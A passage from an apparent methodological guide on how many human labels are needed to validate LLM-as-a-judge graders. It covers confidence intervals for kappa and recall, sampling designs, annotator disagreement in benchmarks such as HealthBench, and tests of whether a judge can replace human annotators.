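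- C is (Po × Pe − 2Pe + Po)².

In the running example, A is 0.0313, B is 0.0017, C is 0.0211 and the denominator is 0.0140, so Q is about 0.85. The standard error is √(0.85 / 200) = 0.065, and kappa is 0.65 plus or minus 0.13. Reducing that margin to 0.10 takes about 325 responses, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,300.

Cantor's tables give Q without the algebra. If both labellers mark half the items positive and kappa is 0.7, Q is 0.51. A margin of 0.05 then requires 1.96² × 0.51 / 0.05² = 784 items, which matches the figure in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* for this case. If both mark 20% positive, Q rises to 0.82 and the number of items to about 1,255.

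A team may only want to show that kappa is above some minimum. In one of Cantor's examples, 131 items give an 80% chance of showing that kappa exceeds 0.3 when it is really 0.5 and the labels split evenly. Narrower gaps require many more items. By the same formula, showing that kappa exceeds 0.6 when it is really 0.7, with 20% positives, takes nearly 600.

Donner and Eliasziw had proposed another method in 1992, based on a goodness-of-fit test, which assumes both labellers have the same rate of positives. Cantor's calculation drops that assumption for two labellers and two labels, so it suits a judge that flags more or less often than people do. Parpia, Koval and Donner, in *Evaluation of confidence intervals for the kappa statistic*, still recommend the goodness-of-fit interval when the two rates differ by less than 10%, as they do in the running example (20% and 24%). *The kappa statistic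 in reliability studies* (2005) also covers sample size, for research on musculoskeletal conditions. For three or four categories, an R package described in CRAN's *Sample Size Estimation Functions for Studies of Interobserver Agreement* does the calculation.

Some studies use a shorter formula. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a validation of dental software, takes the margin to be

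1.96 × √[Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²)]

This shortcut treats chance agreement as a fixed number, although the team estimates it from the same sample. In the running example, it gives the same margin as the full formula, 0.13. At 2% prevalence, however, a margin of 0.05 would require about 8,400 responses under the shortcut and 3,300 under the full formula. The dental study planned for a margin of 0.20 around an expected kappa of 0.35, which required about 56 cases. An interval from 0.15 to 0.55 runs from "slight" to "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, so with that many cases researchers can rule out excellent agreement but can't say much about whether agreement is slight, fair or moderate.

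The bootstrap finds the interval by resampling instead of using a formula. The analyst draws 200 responses with replacement from the 200 in the sample, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates kappa on the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. The bootstrap also works for F1, weighted kappa and other statistics, and Rao and Callison-Burch prefer it to the large-sample formula for agreement statistics.

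### Small samples and perfect scores

The textbook interval for a proportion is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), which relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true scores and counted how often different intervals contained them. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

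[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The judge's recall is 32 out of 40, which gives a textbook interval of 0.68 to 0.92 and a Wilson interval of 0.65 to 0.90. The Wilson interval is shifted towards one half, which guards against overinterpreting a high score from a few items.

The bootstrap performed badly in those simulations too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared a wider range of methods, and Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. For differences between two systems with yes-or-no scores on the same items, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage even at 100. These simulations tested averages and differences, so they don't directly contradict Rao and Callison-Burch on kappa. But a bootstrap can only resample the cases already collected, and a kappa based on three or four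 rare positives is unlikely to have a trustworthy interval by any method.

Both the textbook interval and the bootstrap fail when the judge makes no errors in the sample, because the estimated error rate is zero and the interval has zero width. The rule of three gives a better answer. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n items is (1 − e)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when e is about 3/n. So 30 error-free labels are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and it takes about 300 error-free labels to show that the rate is below 1%.

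Again, n counts only the relevant responses. The judge of Java merge conflicts described earlier had 100% precision in a sample of 292, but it accepted only about 117 solutions, so up to about 2.6% of its acceptances could be wrong. When n is small, the exact calculation is better than the approximation. By that calculation, a judge that catches all eight positives in a sample could have a true recall as low as 0.69.

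Arawjo writes that 100% agreement on 30 samples "raises more questions than it answers". He suggests that teams that want to use such labels to correct a score add two invented items per condition, one with an error in each direction, and disclose them.

### Choosing responses by the judge's verdict

Labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, drawn at random within each group, inflates estimated recall to 0.93. At the judge's true error rates, the annotators would find about 67 positives among the flagged responses and only 5 among the unflagged.

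To correct this, the analyst lets each labelled response stand for the others in its group. The judge flagged 480 of the 2,000 responses, so a flagged one counts as 480 / 100 = 4.8 responses and an unflagged one as 1,520 / 100 = 15.2:

weighted recall = (67 × 4.8) / (67 × 4.8 + 5 × 15.2) = 321.6 / 397.6 = 0.81

The same weights raise specificity from 0.74 to 0.90 and accuracy from 0.81 to 0.88. Precision needs no weights because it uses only flagged responses. Kappa should also come from the weighted table, and a bootstrap should resample within each group.

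With weighting to remove the bias, the equal split narrows the margin on precision from about 0.13 to 0.09 but slightly widens the margin on recall, from 0.12 to 0.13. Most of the uncertainty in recall comes from the missed positives, and each one that the annotators find now stands for 15.2 responses, compared with 10 in a random sample of 200. The best split for recall alone would be about 30 flagged and 170 unflagged responses, which is close to what random sampling gives.

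The problem is worse for rare positives. At 2% prevalence and a true recall of 0.80, a sample of 100 unflagged responses contains no missed positives about 64% of the time, which gives an estimated recall of 1.00. If the sample contains one, the estimate drops to about 0.64. To get a better estimate, the team needs a way to divide the unflagged responses further, such as by the judge's confidence, so that it can label more of the doubtful ones.

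Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested this kind of design on search results in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*. Three open-weight models judged how relevant documents were to a query. The researchers simulated the annotation with existing human labels, adding more until the margin of error fell to 0.05. The model's own label was the best single predictor of whether it had made a mistake, and adding its confidence improved the prediction a little.

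Sampling by these features reduced the labels needed to estimate the average size of the model's errors, by as much as 86% in the best case. For kappa, random sampling needed between 368 and 1,298 labels, depending on the model and collection. Sampling by the model's label saved up to 20% on two collections but needed more labels on the third, where over 85% of the items fell into one group. One model there needed 1,782 labels instead of 1,298. For another, the average stratified estimate was 0.13 when the true kappa was 0.21, an error larger than the margin the procedure had supposedly reached. Sampling by the model's label therefore looks useful for estimating error rates, but a random sample is probably safer for estimating kappa when the labels are lopsided.

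### Hard cases

Teams often fill a validation sample with difficult or suspicious responses, which can change the result considerably. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) ran two audits of an automatic scorer that detected unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Another language model supplied the reference labels in place of people. The scorer's F1 was 0.669 in an audit of 550 responses, which deliberately included many ambiguous ones and many in which the user had put pressure on the model. F1 was 0.916 in the other audit, which used 288 responses balanced across models and prompts.

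The hard sample contained 110 scorer errors (one in five responses), compared with 22 (one in thirteen) in the balanced sample. It was more useful for learning how the scorer fails, but its F1 does not measure the scorer's accuracy across the whole study. Weighting can correct estimates from such a sample only if the team knows each response's chance of selection, and nobody knows that for cases someone picked because they looked interesting. A team that wants both kinds of information should keep a random sample for estimating accuracy and a separate set of hard cases for debugging.

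### When labels are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that each label adds fresh information. Suppose instead that the judge grades 40 responses on five criteria each. That makes 200 decisions, but a judge that misreads a response may get several criteria wrong at once. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per response, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the judge's errors are within a response. With five criteria and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 200 decisions therefore carry about as much information as 200 / 2.2 = 91 independent ones, and the correct interval is about 48% wider than one that assumes independence. Information is also lost this way when many responses share a prompt or a source document.

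Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such predictions on real evaluation results. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems generated from templates, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The simple formula, with ρ estimated from separate pilot data, underestimated the increase by 13% to 21%, mainly because it does not account for the templates coming from a small pool. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two code repositories were still only as informative as about 26 random tasks.

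These correlations are for whether a model solves a problem. A judge's errors could be more or less clustered, but the same formula applies, and a team can estimate ρ from a pilot or an earlier validation of a similar judge.

Rao and Callison-Burch advise that the bootstrap resample whole responses, each with all its criteria, instead of individual decisions. This works only if there are enough clusters, such as responses, to resample. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals from such a bootstrap contained the true score 85% of the time when the clusters were ten templates, 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one repository. Forty responses are probably enough, but a validation sample drawn from three or four long documents is too small, however many labels it contains.

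### More responses or more annotators

A team that can afford 400 human labels could have one person label each of 400 responses or two people label each of 200. For estimating an average, theory favours more responses. With N responses and K labels on each, the variance of the average is

(variance between responses) / N + (variance between labels on the same response) / (N × K)

If the budget fixes N × K, the second term stays the same however the team divides the labels, while the first shrinks as N grows. One label per response is therefore best. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly reports that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

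*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its simulations, collecting more responses on fewer items, up to 100 responses per item, worked better for detecting a difference between two models.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what evaluations measure. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real human ratings to simulate two models, one that behaved like the raters and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. They then looked for the fewest labels needed to tell the two apart. On 350 conversations rated for safety, this took 1,000 labels (100 per item) with a metric that compared the whole spread of human ratings, and 5,000 labels (40 per item) with accuracy against the most common label. On a collection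 of possibly toxic comments, accuracy did best with one label per item.

The simulated flaw was also spread evenly over the items, so any ten conversations would reveal it. Real judges tend to fail on particular kinds of response, which a sample of ten could miss entirely. This is a reason to be cautious about very deep labelling when checking a grader.

Pandita and colleagues also found that earlier calculations were too optimistic because they treated each rating as coming from a new person. When the simulation on toxic comments accounted for raters labelling whole batches, the number of labels needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. This is another form of clustering, since a harsh annotator who labels 100 responses makes the same kind of mistake throughout.

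When a team checks a grader against human labels, errors in those labels bias the result. Suppose a judge and a single annotator are each right 90% of the time and err independently. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of responses, so the judge appears to be 82% accurate, however many responses the team labels. If the reference label is instead the majority vote of three such annotators, it is right 97% of the time, and the judge appears to be 88% accurate.

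A third label is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on 18% of responses with annotators of this quality. Asking a third person to settle only those gives the same majority as labeling every response three times, but takes an average of 2.18 labels per response, or about 436 for 200 responses. If the annotators are already very reliable, the team would do better to use the 236 labels beyond one per response on new responses, and double-label only enough of them to confirm that reliability.

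### Stopping early

A team can label until the interval is narrow enough, as Merlo and colleagues did, rather than choosing a number in advance. This saves effort when the judge is better than expected. But an ordinary 95% interval keeps its guarantee only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. A team that recalculates after every label and stops when the result is satisfactory has many chances to stop on a misleading result. The textbook interval is especially risky because it has zero width if the first few labels all match, so any stopping rule that uses it needs a minimum sample.

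*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops. The LLM judge grades each response as it arrives, and the method randomly selects some responses to send to a person. The selection probability can change over time but must respect a long-run budget. With at least 95% probability, all the intervals in the resulting sequence contain the true value. Because of this guarantee, they are wider than the interval a fixed sample of the same size would give. The method estimates an average score from human and machine labels together, so a team can't use it alone to determine how many labels it needs for recall or kappa.

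A simpler option is to label in two stages. The team first labels 100 responses and uses them to estimate prevalence and the judge's error rates. It then calculates the final sample size from those estimates and labels the rest without checking the result along the way.

### Are 50, 100 or 200 labels enough?

Round numbers like these are often recommended. The table shows what each sample size would give for the judge in the running example, assuming 20% prevalence and independent responses. The last column shows how often a random sample would contain no positives if prevalence were 2%.

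| Responses labelled | Accuracy | Kappa | Recall | No positives at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.91 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.47 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 13% |
| 200 | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.52 to 0.78 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.74 to 0.85 | under 0.1% |

Fifty labels are good for finding out whether something is badly wrong. If a fault affects 5% of responses, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one example. But 50 labels are too few to distinguish a judge that catches half of the positives from one that catches nearly all of them, and the interval for kappa runs from the top of "fair" to "almost perfect".

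A hundred labels can be enough when the difference of interest is very large. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) correctly argues that a sample of 100 can separate rates of 53% and 99% because its margin of error is about 10 points. The same sample would be too small to separate 85% from 90%.

Two hundred labels give a reasonable estimate of accuracy and specificity, and a rough one of kappa. They are too few to estimate recall unless positives are common. At 2% prevalence, only about four of the 200 outputs would be positive.

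Arawjo recommends even fewer labels, at least 30 per condition and never under 15, but for a different purpose, correcting a comparison of average scores. Thirty responses from the running example would include about six positives. If the judge identified five of them, the interval for recall would run from 0.44 to 0.97.

A sample that is large enough overall can also be too small once the team divides it into subgroups. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models anticipate what users need, compared its judge with crowdworkers on 258 items. That left about four items for each combination of model and type of situation, which the paper acknowledges is too few to estimate kappa for individual models. Comparing a grader's error rates between groups takes even more labels. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates, at rates of 20% to 30%, would need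 292 negative responses in each group.

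## What repeated human labelling shows

Labelling more responses gives a more precise estimate of how often a grader matches the reference label, but the reference label can be wrong. Evaluators can check how reliable the reference labels are by having several people label the same responses.

### How often people disagree

In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, physicians marked whether a model's response met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each of which is one criterion applied to one response. Nearly all cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement,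 is therefore only about 0.37.

Agreement varies widely between tasks. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 datasets in which at least three people had labelled each item. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for naming the object in a small photograph, 0.60 for the quality of summaries, 0.38 for moral judgements about anecdotes and 0.20 for the safety of chatbot conversations. It was below 0.05 for preferences between generated videos or synthetic voices, so one person's choice barely helps predict another's.

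### Why people disagree

Annotators disagree because they make mistakes, because the rubric or the output is unclear, because some lack expertise, or because their judgments genuinely differ. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but existing studies only partly separate them.

Slips are easiest to detect when a person labels the same output twice. No HealthBench physician did this, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement comes from slips. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline abnormality, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Some of this inconsistency is probably carelessness and some is wavering over hard cases, but a single label is a poor reference either way.

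HealthBench provides better evidence on unclear material. Physicians had separately tagged part of it by the reason a question was uncertain. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was none. Surprisingly, medical uncertainty alone made almost no difference. Perhaps physicians who are unsure of the right treatment can still agree that a response should admit the uncertainty. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing information would leave most of the disagreement in place.

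Vague criteria also seem to reduce agreement. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians graded responses from 23 model runs on 250 cases. The responses that were hard to grade were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared physicians with two AI systems in simulated consultations, and two patient actors each completed the same ten scenarios. Rankings agreed closely on the total score from a case-specific rubric (Kendall's tau-b of 0.915), while agreement on a general rubric was more variable. This is consistent with specific criteria being easier to apply, though ten scenarios are too few to settle the matter.

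The HealthBench data can't show much about how expertise affects grading, because all the graders were physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of grading within one's own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases he or she received. The RAND pilot described earlier is more informative, because the administrative assistants' essay scores were further from the experts' scores than GPT-4.1's were.

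Real differences of judgement are clearest in preference tasks, where two people can prefer different writing styles without either being wrong. On other tasks, a team can identify these differences by ruling out other causes of disagreement. Asking annotators to relabel some outputs after a few weeks exposes slips, and asking them to give a reason for each label exposes different readings of the rubric. If qualified people still disagree after the team has clarified the rubric, they probably have a real difference of judgement.

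### What errors in the reference do to the score

Even very good annotators can produce a bad reference when positives are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs (2%) are positive, and annotators catch all 200 but wrongly mark 2% of the 9,800 negatives as positive. They add 196 false positives, so about half of the 396 reference positives are wrong. A perfect grader would flag only the 200 real positives, and its measured recall would be 200 / 396 = 0.51.

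The next table gives the recall a perfect grader would appear to have at different prevalences if annotators make this kind of error independently.

| Prevalence | One annotator as reference | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.90 |

Taking the majority label of three annotators removes most random errors, because two annotators rarely make the same random mistake on the same output. It helps much less if some outputs mislead all three. If half of the wrong labels at 2% prevalence fall on such outputs, a perfect grader's apparent recall is only about 0.66, even when measured against the majority label.

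Annotators who miss positives cause the opposite problem. If they catch only 160 of the 200, a perfect grader still flags all 200, including the 40 that they labelled negative, so its precision appears to be 0.80.

A remedy that takes little work is to have an expert recheck every reference positive, which here means 396 outputs instead of 10,000. Rechecking only the outputs on which the grader and the reference differ, a practice known in medical testing as discrepant analysis, unfairly favours the grader. Corrections to those outputs can only raise its score, and the expert never reviews errors that the grader shares with the reference.

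### Combining several labels

A majority vote is simple and corrects independent mistakes well, but it discards information, since a vote of three to two counts the same as five to nothing. When opinion in a population is split 60 to 40, the majority among five randomly chosen annotators differs from the population's majority 32% of the time.

In adjudication, annotators discuss a conflict or another person settles it. Unlike in voting, an annotator who noticed a sentence that the other two missed can point to it and change their minds. But the most senior or most stubborn person may get their way instead.

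Adjudication also changes what an agreement statistic measures. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction. Three of them labelled 299 responses independently, discussed the conflicting cases and then finalised their own labels, keeping the originals if they remained unconvinced. Kappa between pairs of annotators, calculated on the finalised labels, was between 0.81 and 0.94, which measures their agreement after discussion.

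These values do not show how well three people working alone would agree. Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of outputs, with labels evenly split, so that kappa is 0.60. If they then settle three quarters of their conflicts by talking, agreement rises to 95% and kappa to 0.90, although the rubric is no clearer to the next annotator. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state that their figures are not independent agreement. A team should therefore calculate agreement from the labels before discussion, but score the grader against the finalised labels, which may be a better reference than the originals.

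In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the true labels. The method starts by treating the majority votes as correct and estimating each annotator's recall and specificity against them. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each output is positive, re-estimates the rates from these probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

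A model that estimates each annotator's error rates can overrule a majority vote. Suppose prevalence is 2% and three annotators each catch 90% of positives, but one wrongly flags 0.5% of negatives while the other two flag 10%. If only those two flag an output, the majority label is positive, but the probability that the output is positive is only 14%. The model assumes that every output has one true label and that, given this label, annotators err independently. It therefore gives too much weight to their agreement when the same persuasive answer misleads them all. It also needs enough labels from each person to estimate that person's error rates, which is difficult when positives are rare.

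The last option is to keep all the labels and report the grader's results separately for unanimous and divided outputs. The sycophancy grader matched the majority label on 93.3% of the 269 outputs where all three annotators agreed, and on 78.6% of the 28 where they split. A grader that often disagrees with a unanimous label probably has a fault, whereas frequent disagreement with a two-to-one majority may only mean that it matches the minority label. Two or three labels are too few to estimate how opinion is distributed on any single output.

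### When more than one label is valid

Keeping every label doesn't help if the labelling form kept raters from expressing uncertainty. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual forced choice, in which a rater picks one label, with a response set, in which the rater picks every label that would be reasonable.

When raters must choose one label, their votes don't show how many of them would accept each label. Suppose 30% of raters think a comment can only be called toxic, 30% think it can only be called harmless, and 40% think either label is reasonable. If nine in ten of that last group choose "harmless" when forced, the comment gets 34% toxic votes, even though 70% of raters would accept "toxic". It would also get 34% if no rater found both labels reasonable and only 34% accepted "toxic".

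Guerdan and colleagues describe the process for each item as

forced-choice shares = F × E × response-set shares

The response-set shares describe the views that raters would hold after careful thought. The matrix E contains the chances that a slip changes a rater's set, and F contains the chances of picking each label from a given set. Treating E and F as the same for all raters is a simplification.

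This matters for grader validation because a judge and a person can both be unsure about a comment and still label it differently. If people choose "harmless" when unsure and the judge chooses "toxic", the judge loses points for its default label rather than for misunderstanding the comment. A judge that understands comments less well but has the same default as the raters could score higher.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets, though a typical team would lose less. When the options are yes and no, collecting response sets takes little extra work, because adding a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, collects the same information.

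### Human agreement as the standard

Evaluators often argue that a grader is good enough once it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *ClinConsensus* calls agreement between physicians "a realistic reference point" for automated judges. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews for medical questions, used GPT-4.1 as its grader partly for this reason. On 3,000 HealthBench examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more (macro-F1 0.707) than physicians agreed with each other (0.681).

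The argument has some merit. If people are right on 90% of outputs and everyone, including the grader, makes errors independently, two people agree on 82%, as the previous section calculated. A grader that agrees with each of them on 82% must then also be right on 90%.

By the same arithmetic, a grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. A perfect grader would agree with each person on 90% of outputs, because only the person would make mistakes. GPT-4.1's result therefore isn't necessarily a sign of a problem, and a grader that only matches human agreement may still have room to improve.

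However, the comparison is often unfair, because reports may compare a grader's agreement with the majority vote to the agreement between two individuals. In this example, the grader would agree with a majority of three 88% of the time, as calculated earlier, while two people agree 82% of the time. The grader would look better than the people, although it is exactly as accurate as each of them. A fair comparison scores the grader and one person against the same other people.

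Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose 10% of outputs are fluent, confident and wrong, and both the people and the grader accept all of them. The grader then agrees with people on every output but is right on 90%. A better grader that caught those errors would agree with people on 90%, so it would rank lower in the validation. Language models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so they are likely to share some human mistakes. Repeated labelling can't reveal these mistakes, because everyone repeats them. To find them, the team needs some outputs whose correct label it knows by other means, such as outputs in which it has planted errors.

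A grader can also agree with humans as well as they agree with each other and still give a biased result. The sycophancy grader had a kappa of 0.84 with the human majority, within the range that the annotators reached with each other. But all 24 of its errors were false positives. It flagged 51.8% of responses, while the majority flagged 43.8% and no single annotator flagged more than 46.5%. It would overstate the rate of sycophancy by eight percentage points, even though it looks acceptable as a substitute for another annotator.

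The standard is also low where people agree poorly. Matching physicians whose kappa with each other is about 0.37 does not show that a grader can reliably tell good responses from bad ones. The judge that Alnasser and colleagues used also met this standard, yet missed most of the labels on which both experts agreed.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with human agreement into a statistical test. It is for deciding whether a judge can replace a human annotator, and it makes the fair comparison described above. For categorical labels it works as follows:

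1. Set one annotator aside. For each output, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the excluded annotator.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the excluded annotator's, and how often the reverse is true. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
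4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators against whom the judge passed. If it is at least 0.5, the judge can replace a human annotator.

The test in step 3 is a paired t-test. An output scores +1 if the annotator did better, −1 if the judge did better and 0 for a tie. With n outputs, an average score d̄ and a standard deviation s,

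t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Suppose that on 100 outputs the judge does worse than an expert on 15, better on 5 and equally well on 80. Then d̄ is 0.10 and s is about 0.44. The judge passes with ε at 0.2, where t is −2.3, but fails with ε at 0.1, where t is 0. So a judge that loses three times as often as it wins can replace an expert under the suggested allowance. This may be reasonable, since experts are expensive, but passing does not mean the judge is as good as the experts.

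The test assumes that the sampled outputs are representative and that the annotators' collective view is close to the truth. It also requires annotators who have labelled many of the same outputs. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 outputs, and found that an ε of 0.1 usually requires 100 to 150 outputs. They tried six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some prompting method on nine of the datasets. Results depended on what the models had to label. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

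Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, used the test in a study of 116 French middle-school students who solved science problems with a chatbot. People rated a random sample of about 10% of the material, and GPT-4o graded the rest only after passing the test. Including GPT-4o with the human annotators raised alpha from 0.740 to 0.752 for scoring the students' answers and from 0.763 to 0.825 for rating the chatbot's responses. The winning rate was 1.00 on both tasks. They write that GPT-4o "outperformed" each annotator on the chatbot's responses, but a winning rate of 1.00 shows only that it was not worse than any of them by more than the allowance.

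Calderon and colleagues warn that weak annotators make the test easier to pass, and advise reporting human agreement alongside the result. The test is also unreliable when a label is rare. Suppose 2% of outputs are positive, and annotators catch 80% of these but wrongly flag 2% of the rest. A judge that never flags anything would then do better than an excluded annotator on about 2% of outputs and worse on about 1%, so it would pass easily. Something similar happened when people rated whether summaries were consistent with their source. They gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model that passed was the one that also gave it almost every time. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

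The newer AltRA-Test, by a team that includes all three of them, avoids some of these problems. It repeatedly resamples the outputs, draws three human labels for each, replaces one with the judge's label and compares alpha before and after. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (one minus alpha) in at least 95% of the resamples. Because alpha corrects for chance, the judge that never flags anything would fail on a large sample, with alpha dropping from about 0.35 to 0.17. The test also works when different people have labelled different outputs, as in most crowdsourcing.

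Omar and colleagues ran this test on 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The judge passed in 35% of them with a standard prompt and in 47% with its best prompt. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. One dataset of photographs had independent correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is encouraging, but people name the objects in photographs correctly 94% of the time.

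Both tests depend on the annotators, so neither can detect a mistake that the judge shares with them. Omar and colleagues also advise against using their test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random begins to pass once alpha drops below 0.1. A judge can also match a pool of annotators overall without matching every group in it. On the dataset about chatbot safety, four models passed with all annotators pooled, but three of them failed when compared with Latinx annotators alone.

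He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, instead require that replacing a person with the model leave alpha almost unchanged in either direction. Their model met this condition for film ratings but not for judgements about political statements. The condition suits research on how opinions vary, but in grading, a judge would fail it for being more consistent than people.

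### One trusted expert or several annotators

All these methods need several annotators, and many teams have only one person whose judgement they trust. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies use a single domain expert, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, as a "benevolent dictator" who sets the standard of quality. This avoids conflicting labels and long arguments, and the expert can still take advice. Organisations that work across several fields or cultures may need more annotators.

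The case for relying on one expert is strongest when that expert's opinion defines the standard. If a company's head of support decides what counts as a good reply, another person's disagreement isn't evidence of an error. One expert can also be a better reference than three people who don't understand the subject, since most of them may share the same misconception.

The case for using a single annotator is weaker when the result is supposed to describe something beyond one person's opinion, such as whether medical advice is safe. In HealthBench, physicians' identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, which Borgohain and Mariathas treat as a small effect. But their estimate implies a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points between physicians' pass rates, so two physicians chosen at random would differ by about 7 points on average. If one physician graded two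 models, a benchmark could reliably report a real difference of 5 points between them, even if both pass rates were well above or below the average physician's.

*One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, shows how relying on a single expert can mislead. A physician graded the severity of 20 facts without seeing the grades that language models had given them. The physician agreed with the models on 14 facts, and gave lower grades to four of the seven that the models had called critical. The audit doesn't conclude that the models exaggerate severity, as these grades alone would suggest, because other gradings, including one by an independent clinician, differed on the direction of the error.

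A team with one main expert can measure the risk of relying on that person with fairly little extra labelling. The expert labels the whole validation sample and relabels a few dozen outputs some weeks later, and a second qualified person independently labels a random part of the sample. If the two experts differ mostly on borderline outputs, one expert is probably enough. If one of them is consistently stricter, the team should report the grader's results against each expert separately.

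When no second expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less qualified annotators and testing whether the judge matches the expert better than they do. Passing this test shows that the judge is a better substitute for the expert than those annotators, which is a low standard if they know little about the subject.

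## Comparisons of many graders on the same human labels

Once people have labelled a set of outputs, researchers can run many graders on it and see which comes closest to the labels. Several public test sets exist for this purpose, including MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. They found that capable LLM judges agreed substantially with human preferences.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

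Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 LLM judges from nine providers on MT-Bench and two newer sets, and collected about 541,000 judgements. The judges ranged from small open models such as Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026. Each judge read two answers to the same request and picked the better one. Exact match is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matched the reference label.

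| Benchmark | Pairs | What the label records | Exact match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | The answer an expert preferred, or a tie | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | The answer that is objectively correct | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | The chosen answer in a chosen-and-rejected pair | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

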